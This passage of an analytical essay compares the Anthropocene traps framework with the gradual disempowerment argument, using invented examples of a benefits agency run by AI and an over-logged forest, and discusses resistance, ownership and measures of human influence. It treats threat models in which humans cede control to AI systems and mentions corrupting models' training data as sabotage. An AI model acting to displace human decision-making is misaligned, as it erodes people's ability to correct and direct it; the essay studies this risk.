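Their finding about approval matters more for the theory, because step 3 requires competition to reward products that take over human judgement. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with this potential more often than to conversations in general, which is a small sign that customers might reward such products. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret. In a separate test, a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training neither discouraged disempowering answers nor strongly favoured them.

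The study does not test whether institutions stop responding to people. Someone who lets Claude write a message to a boyfriend still has a job and a vote. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this kind of reliance could still affect institutions, because people working with AI will probably outcompete people working alone before AI replaces either. If the mixed teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, the economy and culture could drift away from those values. The researchers did not measure whether this happens.

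The Polish doctors' apparent loss of skill is also only indirect evidence, because their hospitals still needed them. Sharma and colleagues hold that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to understand the world or act on their values. To test step 4 directly, researchers could follow governments for years as more of their revenue came from AI companies and less from wages, and check whether they spent less on schools and healthcare than similar governments elsewhere.

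### Would people just let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the gradual accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues both include only positive feedback, in which each loss causes further losses. In Jedlička's reading, they neglect negative feedback, in which a loss provokes a response that limits it. They therefore treat society as passive, although new technology has often led to organised resistance.

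The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded limits on AI. Jedlička also mentions hunger strikes against AI development and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Many workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

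Countries may also take different paths. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's protections for workers could soften the effect of job losses, while the Communist Party's control over China's economy gives it other ways to intervene. If people kept their influence in even one large region, disempowerment would not be global.

The word "only" is too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and says negative feedback may contain a growing problem for a time. Citizens in the scenario also resist surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. But these forces have little effect on the outcome, so the criticism is largely fair.

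Kulveit and colleagues can give a better answer, because their theory predicts when resistance should fail. Hollywood's writers had power when they went on strike because the studios needed scripts. People whose work nobody needs would not have that power, and Jedlička notes that the researchers expect automated security forces to contain a revolt.

Both sides can be right at different times. Suppose that each year people lose further influence equal to 10% of what they have already lost. Resistance can win back up to 15% of the lost influence a year, in proportion to the influence people still have. While they keep 80% of their original influence, they win back 12% a year and the loss shrinks. At 60% they win back only 9%, and the loss grows. At two thirds, the gains and losses are equal. (The figures are invented, but any resistance that depends on people's remaining influence will weaken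 as that influence declines.) If this is roughly right, early resistance is worth far more than late resistance, and Jedlička's examples all come from the early period.

Jedlička reports a 2026 study in which children became attached within days to robots that could not even speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Adults who grow up with such attachments may defend AI, while others may feel that it restricts their freedom and turn against it.

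Jedlička's own proposal is the "social singularity", a social upheaval that happens before very advanced AI exists, because people expect such AI to arrive. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money. A warning about AI can have the opposite effect and prevent what it predicts. This makes the forecast less certain, but it is hardly a reason to stop warning people.

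Jedlička offers no alternative forecast, and accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out, that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power, and that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The criticism is still a good case against treating disempowerment as the default outcome.

### Owners and voters who stay in charge

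*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if most people lost their jobs, power would become severely concentrated, but some humans would still have plenty of it. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI does earn wages, governments can tax those wages. Wealthy humans would decide what AI-made culture gets produced because they would be paying for it, and the leaders of a few countries and companies would have strong reasons to stay in control.

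In a hypothetical economy of 100 people, ten own 80% of the capital, and all 100 earn the same from work. Then AI takes over all the work and doubles total income.

| Source of income | Ten owners | Other 90 people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, before AI | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Capital, before AI | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| All income, before AI | 38 | 62 | 100 |
| All income (capital only), after AI | 160 | 40 | 200 |

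The 90 lose about a third of their income while the economy doubles. A 14% tax on the owners would make up the loss and still leave the owners more than three times as rich as before. But the 90 used to earn most of their income from work they could withhold, and now they can only ask for a share. The owners' objection therefore challenges only the claim that everyone loses power, and the argument still holds almost entirely for most people.

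Duvenaud answered the objection in a January 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin by pointing to the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth from industry. Kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

The aristocrats are a weak parallel because they did not own the factories, whereas today's investors do own the AI companies. The kings are a better parallel because they kept their titles while ministers and parliaments came to run the country. A chief executive who approves whatever an AI system recommends could end up in the same position. But the aristocrats and kings lost power to other people, and there is no historical example of a society in which every human lost it.

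Perhaps for this reason, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also tries to build the best version of the theory. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Businesses gain an advantage by using AI that sometimes pursues worthless projects of its own but never tries to seize power. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, and most prefer AI that plays down the danger. A careful minority keeps its money and its judgement, but its share of the world shrinks.

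Such a minority could lose influence while growing richer. If careful owners began with half of all resources and earned 5% a year while everything else grew by 10% a year, they would be about eleven times as rich after 50 years but hold only 9% of the total. The notes describe this version as more convincing than expected. They still estimate that all humans losing power after developers have solved technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

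People without jobs could still vote for the 14% tax or for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but this might not make them secure. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Duvenaud said that people with no other income might become something like full-time activists, competing to persuade the government to give their group more. The resources that keep one person alive might instead support a great many virtual beings, and supporting the human could begin to look irresponsible.

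The second half of that prediction is very speculative. Voters would have strong reason to reject a party that wanted to spend their income on software, and they could do so as long as elections were fair and governments accepted the result. The first half is more plausible, since pensioners and farmers already lobby for their payments. A right to a share of AI's income would be easier to win while most voters still have jobs and can strike for it.

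## Where the two accounts agree and differ

The Anthropocene traps framework and the disempowerment argument both describe a society that takes one sensible step after another and ends up in a situation it can hardly leave. Both give reason to act early, while people can still bargain. They differ over what people lose along the way and whether they will still be able to turn back.

### Common ground

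In both accounts, long-term harm can arise without anyone intending it. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic and an insurer that replaces its clerks with software are each solving a real problem. The effects build up slowly, and anyone who holds back may lose out to rivals who don't.

Harm also spreads between domains. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues judged that traps often make each other worse and rarely milder. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies enriched by AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them richer still. Both teams allow that powerful actors may defend a harmful course because they profit from it.

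Kulveit and colleagues expect economic growth to bring apparent prosperity, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". "Masking" is also the framework's name for its third phase.

They also describe "shifting the burden", a structure that system dynamics researchers have recommended for analysing the traps. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI companies, citizens have an income but depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. The burden of keeping the economy working in people's interests shifts to the state, which now has less reason to take it on.

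### Two literatures that have hardly met

None of the traps study's 201 references is a work of AI safety. The study could not have cited the disempowerment paper by Kulveit and colleagues, which came out a year later. Kulveit and colleagues cite neither the traps study nor any other research on social-ecological resilience. They do cite Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, which is closer to that research because it is about a society's declining ability to absorb shocks, and they name systems ecology as a field that might help.

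Both papers cite Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's book on cultural evolution, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, but they give competition between groups opposite roles. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a safeguard, because a society with a ruinous culture tends to lose out to its neighbours. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues argue that it has driven societies to become larger and use more resources, and add that humanity as a whole has no outside rival.

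Together, these points suggest that the guardrail is weak at the global level even without AI, though neither team says so explicitly. If the whole world adopts a harmful practice, no healthier society is left to outcompete it.

A few other works connect the fields. *Large language models in climate and sustainability policy* (2025) cites the traps study, but it is about climate policy, not the loss of human influence. In *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) draws on polycrisis research to argue that existing approaches to AI, including AI safety, neglect feedback and long-term change in whole systems. This criticism is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument is almost entirely about such feedback. It is fairer where it concerns nature, which they barely discuss.

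### Point by point

| Question | Anthropocene traps | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What do people lose? | Well-being | Influence |
| What is AI? | The indicator, with robotics, for one trap among fourteen | A replacement for the people society runs on |
| What prevents a return? | Permanence of the technology | Loss of bargaining power |
| Where is the biosphere? | At the centre, because well-being depends on it | At the edge, mainly as land and energy that AI could take |
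| What is the evidence? | Expert judgement, trends and published research | Reasoning, economic figures and historical parallels |
| What is the remedy? | Capacities for recognising traps and changing course | Limits on AI's influence and support for people's |

A focus on well-being and a focus on influence differ less than they seem to. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment across several continents would harm well-being, so it would be bad on both accounts. The accounts can differ only over cases where people live well but no longer have much say in decisions.

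Which account is right about AI's role depends on how much human work AI eventually replaces. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and that workers have received around 60% of its income for over a century. These figures show how much the economy has depended on people, but not that this dependence is ending. If AI replaces only some kinds of work, it is reasonable to list it as one trap among others, such as chemical pollution. If it replaces nearly all of them, the list is misleading, because AI would weaken the people who have to deal with the other thirteen traps.

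The two obstacles to return are independent. A government might be able to switch off its AI systems but have no reason to, because it no longer needs the people who want them off. Even citizens who kept all their bargaining power could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

The traps framework has better evidence overall because it includes problems that already exist, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. That holds whatever one thinks of the phase a panel assigned to them. Nobody can point to a society that AI has disempowered. But the traps study has little evidence about AI in particular, so its evidence for other traps doesn't make its entry on AI more reliable. Kulveit and colleagues at least describe a mechanism that researchers could test.

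The remedies overlap in measurement, foresight and international agreement, but they can also conflict. A government worried about overshoot might let an AI system allocate water and fishing rights because it can track an ecosystem more closely than any committee. Kulveit and colleagues would see this as humans losing control of another public decision. Such a conflict is plausible, since *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), a report on AI in the sustainability sciences, has chapters on fresh water, the oceans and collective decisions. It would arise if the system replaced a committee rather than informing it.

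### One agency under both accounts

In an invented example, a national tax and benefits agency has 10,000 caseworkers, who decide ten million cases a year and get 4% of them wrong. Over ten years the agency hands this work to AI, which gets 2% wrong. By the end, 200 people remain to review decisions, and each can check 1,000 cases a year.

Someone using the traps framework would follow the agency through the four phases:

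1. **Initiation:** AI clears a backlog that had kept families waiting for months.
2. **Scaling:** Agencies on other continents copy the system. Without this step the problem would be too local to count as an Anthropocene trap.
3. **Masking:** The system makes 200,000 mistakes a year, mostly about people with irregular incomes. Ministers see that the error rate has halved. The reviewers, checking cases at random, find about 4,000 of the mistakes.
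4. **Trapping:** A court orders the agency to have people decide these cases again, but hardly anyone is left who can.

This does not obviously do more harm than good, because the old caseworkers made twice as many mistakes. But their mistakes fell more or less at random, and most families can get through one bad year, whereas a family that receives too little every year may lose its home. The practice has become maladaptive if the damage from repeating mistakes on the same families outweighs the benefit of making fewer mistakes overall.

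Kulveit and colleagues would start with the caseworkers. They note that officials apply the law with discretion, so even a rigid state depends on human judgement. A caseworker can excuse a widow's late form or refuse an order that seems illegal, and 10,000 caseworkers can strike.

Hardly anyone would train for the job once it seemed likely to disappear, so the agency might lose its expertise before the AI was ready. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

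The caseworkers also kept the law fairly simple, because parliament could not pass rules they couldn't apply. AI removes that limit. If the rulebook grew from 500 pages to 50,000, every decision might be correct and claimants might be better off, but no citizen could read the rules or argue with them unaided. Someone using the traps framework would look for harm to claimants, whereas under the disempowerment argument the rulebook is a warning sign even before anyone is harmed.

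In this version, the two accounts lead to much the same advice, which is to keep enough trained caseworkers and rules they can understand.

### Content but powerless

In another version of the story, there are no mistakes. Payments arrive on time, fraud falls and people say in surveys that they are happy with the agency. Then voters elect a government that has promised to raise disability benefits. Nobody in parliament can draft the change without the AI, which works it into the 50,000 pages along with hundreds of adjustments. A year later, the payments are almost the same as before. The next government tries and gets the same result.

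This is disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a very similar state, with less crime, less corruption and better public services, in which people still vote but their votes hardly affect important decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. If parliament could scrap the rulebook and train new caseworkers within five years, citizens would have lost control only temporarily.

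This is harder to call a trap, because the framework measures harm by well-being, and these citizens have better services and are more content. The framework counts people's ability to fulfil their goals as part of subjective well-being, so the campaigners for disability benefits have lost something. But most citizens never wanted to change the rules. For them it is a trap only if losing control is itself a loss of well-being, a question Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues do not settle.

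They do accept harm that researchers expect in future, so the case could also be included on that basis. Suppose the old agency provides a benefit worth 8 a year, because its staff adjust the rules whenever conditions change. The AI agency provides 10 a year until conditions change and 4 a year from then on, because nobody can adjust its rules. If the chance of such a change is 5% a year, the AI agency's expected benefit in year *t* is 4 + 6 × 0.95^*t*, which falls below 8 in year 8.

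Yet in year 8 there is still a 66% chance that nothing has changed and everyone is better off than before. In that case, an indicator of present well-being would show success, although the old agency would have been the better choice for every year from then on. So control has practical value as a kind of insurance, even for people who do not care about it for its own sake.

That is a good reason to count lost control among the signs of a trap, but the two accounts still disagree. If the AI adjusted its own rules perfectly whenever conditions changed, well-being would never fall and the insurance would be worthless. Kulveit and colleagues would still object that humanity had lost the ability to direct its own future, while someone who cares only about well-being would not object.

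### In control and running out of forest

In the other variation, the agency keeps its caseworkers and voters can change any rule. The government uses AI to find valuable timber, plan roads and issue permits, and the agency pays the proceeds to citizens. The forest holds 1,000 units of timber and grows by 3%, or 30 units, a year. People used to cut 25 units a year, but now they cut 60.

| Year | Timber left | Timber cut each year |
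|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 10 | 656 | 60 |
| 20 | 194 | 60 |
| 24 | 0 | Less than 60, then none |

For more than twenty years, voters receive over twice the income they had before. They can vote to stop the logging at any election, but any government that proposes this has to explain why payments must fall this year to prevent a loss that is still distant. If many countries do the same, this is a trap in the framework's sense, driven by overshoot and short-termism. Yet nobody has lost influence to AI, because people still decide whether to cut down the trees that the machines find.

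Children born in year 15 have lost the chance to decide anything about the forest, and a defender of the disempowerment argument might call this disempowerment. But people have always used up things that their descendants might have wanted. If the term covered this case, it would also cover almost any environmental damage, whether or not AI had a part in it.

Self-driving cars show how people can remain in charge and still get a worse result from a more efficient machine. Pérez-Ortiz cites an estimate that automation cuts a car's operating emissions by 21% on average, through better fuel economy. But easier travel also encourages people to drive further, and estimates of the increase in household mileage range from 2% to 47%. These figures imply a change in emissions of between −19% and +16%, breaking even at about 27% more driving. Assessing the car alone would leave out the effect of the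 extra driving.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, also covers the hardware and data centres that such systems use and the waste they produce. These put pressure on ecosystems even when the software does exactly what voters want.

### Who would be left to change course?

The traps framework and all five capacities it proposes depend on people being able to notice that they are on a harmful course and agree to leave it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that disempowerment may subvert the mechanisms society normally uses to correct itself.

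*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. The Anthropocene traps framework describes a similar capacity to recognise traps and set goals for leaving them. If many small, often rational decisions to delegate to AI erode this capacity, humanity could become less able to escape any of the traps.

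*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes one way this could happen in a future where AI matches people at most work. Institutions respond to whatever attracts the most attention, and careful human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive. The institutions hand more decisions to AI, people get out of practice at making them, and eventually nobody can challenge the results. The argument links the framework's short-termism trap to the loss of influence.

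It goes too far in calling short-sighted policy the primary mechanism. The benefits agency delegated its work because AI made half as many mistakes, which would be a good reason even for a government that planned fifty years ahead.

*Both adaptive and transformative capacities are necessary to navigate global polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Delannoy and colleagues, 2026), the traps researchers' study of 23 resilience capacities, describes something similar. It found that many of these capacities are in a "coevolutionary struggle" with the polycrisis. In about 70% of the cases where a trap undermines a capacity, that capacity could also help against the trap. The framework therefore already contains, in general form, the idea that a trap can destroy the means of escaping it.

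The framework does not yet apply the idea to AI, because the coders found no capacity that technological autonomy directly undermines. It does link the loss of local social capital to a weaker capacity for collective action, but it attributes that loss to digital life replacing meetings between neighbours. The framework should also have a place for workers who lose their power to strike because software can do their jobs.

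A more basic gap is that an institution can have many of these capacities and still ignore its citizens. The agency's AI might learn from every case, foresee next year's demand and reorganise itself overnight. It would be highly adaptable, but voters still could not raise disability benefits. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues want societies to change through inclusive processes, but a score for learning or foresight would not show who had been included. Kulveit and colleagues add the missing question of whether the institution still has any reason to adapt in people's favour.

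### Does Jedlička's criticism fit the traps as well?

Jedlička's objection that accounts of gradual AI risk leave out resistance applies to part of the traps framework. Both of its main loops reinforce themselves, and its diagrams include no link from harm to a response that reduces it. The four phases also run in one direction. The researchers discuss ways out at length, but separately from the model of how a trap develops, so the model does not show public anger delaying the next phase.

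Jedlička also criticises the assumption that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The traps study gives each trap one worldwide rating, either a single phase or a range such as 2–3. If European countries kept human caseworkers by law while others dismissed theirs, that rating could not show which countries were in a later phase.

The charge that the public is treated as passive fits the framework less well. The study reports falling numbers of nuclear warheads, cheaper renewable energy and coalitions of cities that act on climate change. It also does not forecast what society will do, whereas Jedlička mainly criticizes scenarios of how the future will unfold. The framework's model leaves out resistance, but the study does not deny that resistance exists.

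Jedlička also gives some support to both accounts. One mechanism in the critique is lock-in, which can follow from a political decision as easily as from a technical advantage. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, for example, settled a conflict between railway companies over the width of their tracks. Jedlička thinks that societies have often avoided technological traps by correcting themselves, but warns against survivorship bias. Anyone who looks back at past dangers belongs to a society that survived them, so a good record is weak evidence about a technology that could replace the people who make the corrections.

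People can still strike, vote and go to court, so the framework's assumption that collective action can work is reasonable for now. It is less safe for a world in which AI does most of the work. Researchers should measure how far people can still change course, which neither team has yet done.

### What each could take from the other

The borrowings suggested here are inferences, since neither team discusses the other's work.

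The traps framework's entry on AI tracks investment and new forms of the technology, and it could also include a measure of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several candidates, including AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. These all measure human influence indirectly, since a company might let AI make most of its decisions and still reverse any that its staff or customers complained about.

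A more direct measure would track whether people's attempts to change something succeed. Researchers could take every amendment to the benefit rules in a given year and check whether it took effect, how long that took, and whether claimants received what parliament intended. If nine out of ten amendments worked before the agency adopted AI and only three out of ten afterwards, citizens would have lost influence even if they were content. Researchers would have to allow for amendments that were badly written or failed because the money ran out.

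They would also have to ask whose influence they were measuring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong influence, and acknowledges that this leaves open how agency is distributed. A society of 100 people would average 0.19 if ten people scored 1 and 90 scored 0.1, or if everyone scored 0.19. A single average would hide the kind of inequality that critics of the traps framework already complain about.

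The framework's phases could give the disempowerment account a rough order of stages. Kulveit and colleagues ask beyond which thresholds human influence is in serious danger, but do not propose any. In the scaling phase, AI takes over work but people can easily take it back. In the masking phase, services look good while fewer attempts to change them succeed. In the trapping phase, people try to regain control and fail. The stages would need a path back to earlier ones, or they would repeat the fault that Jedlička found.

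To include counter-forces, researchers could copy the method of the capacities study. They would list the ways people can push back, such as strikes, elections, lawsuits and officials' refusal to obey, then judge which ones AI weakens and which could slow it. Strikes would probably fall into both groups, because they can delay automation but lose their force as it advances. Lawsuits might remain effective for longer, since a court does not need the claimant's labour, though this would be less reassuring if AI also wrote the judgments.

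The biosphere would be the largest addition. Kulveit and colleagues mention the danger that AI will compete with people for resources, and quote a forecast by the researcher Andrew Critch in which people cede control to AI and then die out through pollution, resource depletion or war. They do not develop the connection to the biosphere, but their argument suggests one. Governments protect air, water and farmland partly because they need healthy workers and taxpayers. Machines need cooling water and stable power, but they do not breathe or eat. A state that ran on machines would have less reason to keep the air clean or the soil fertile, and people harmed by the neglect would have less power to object.
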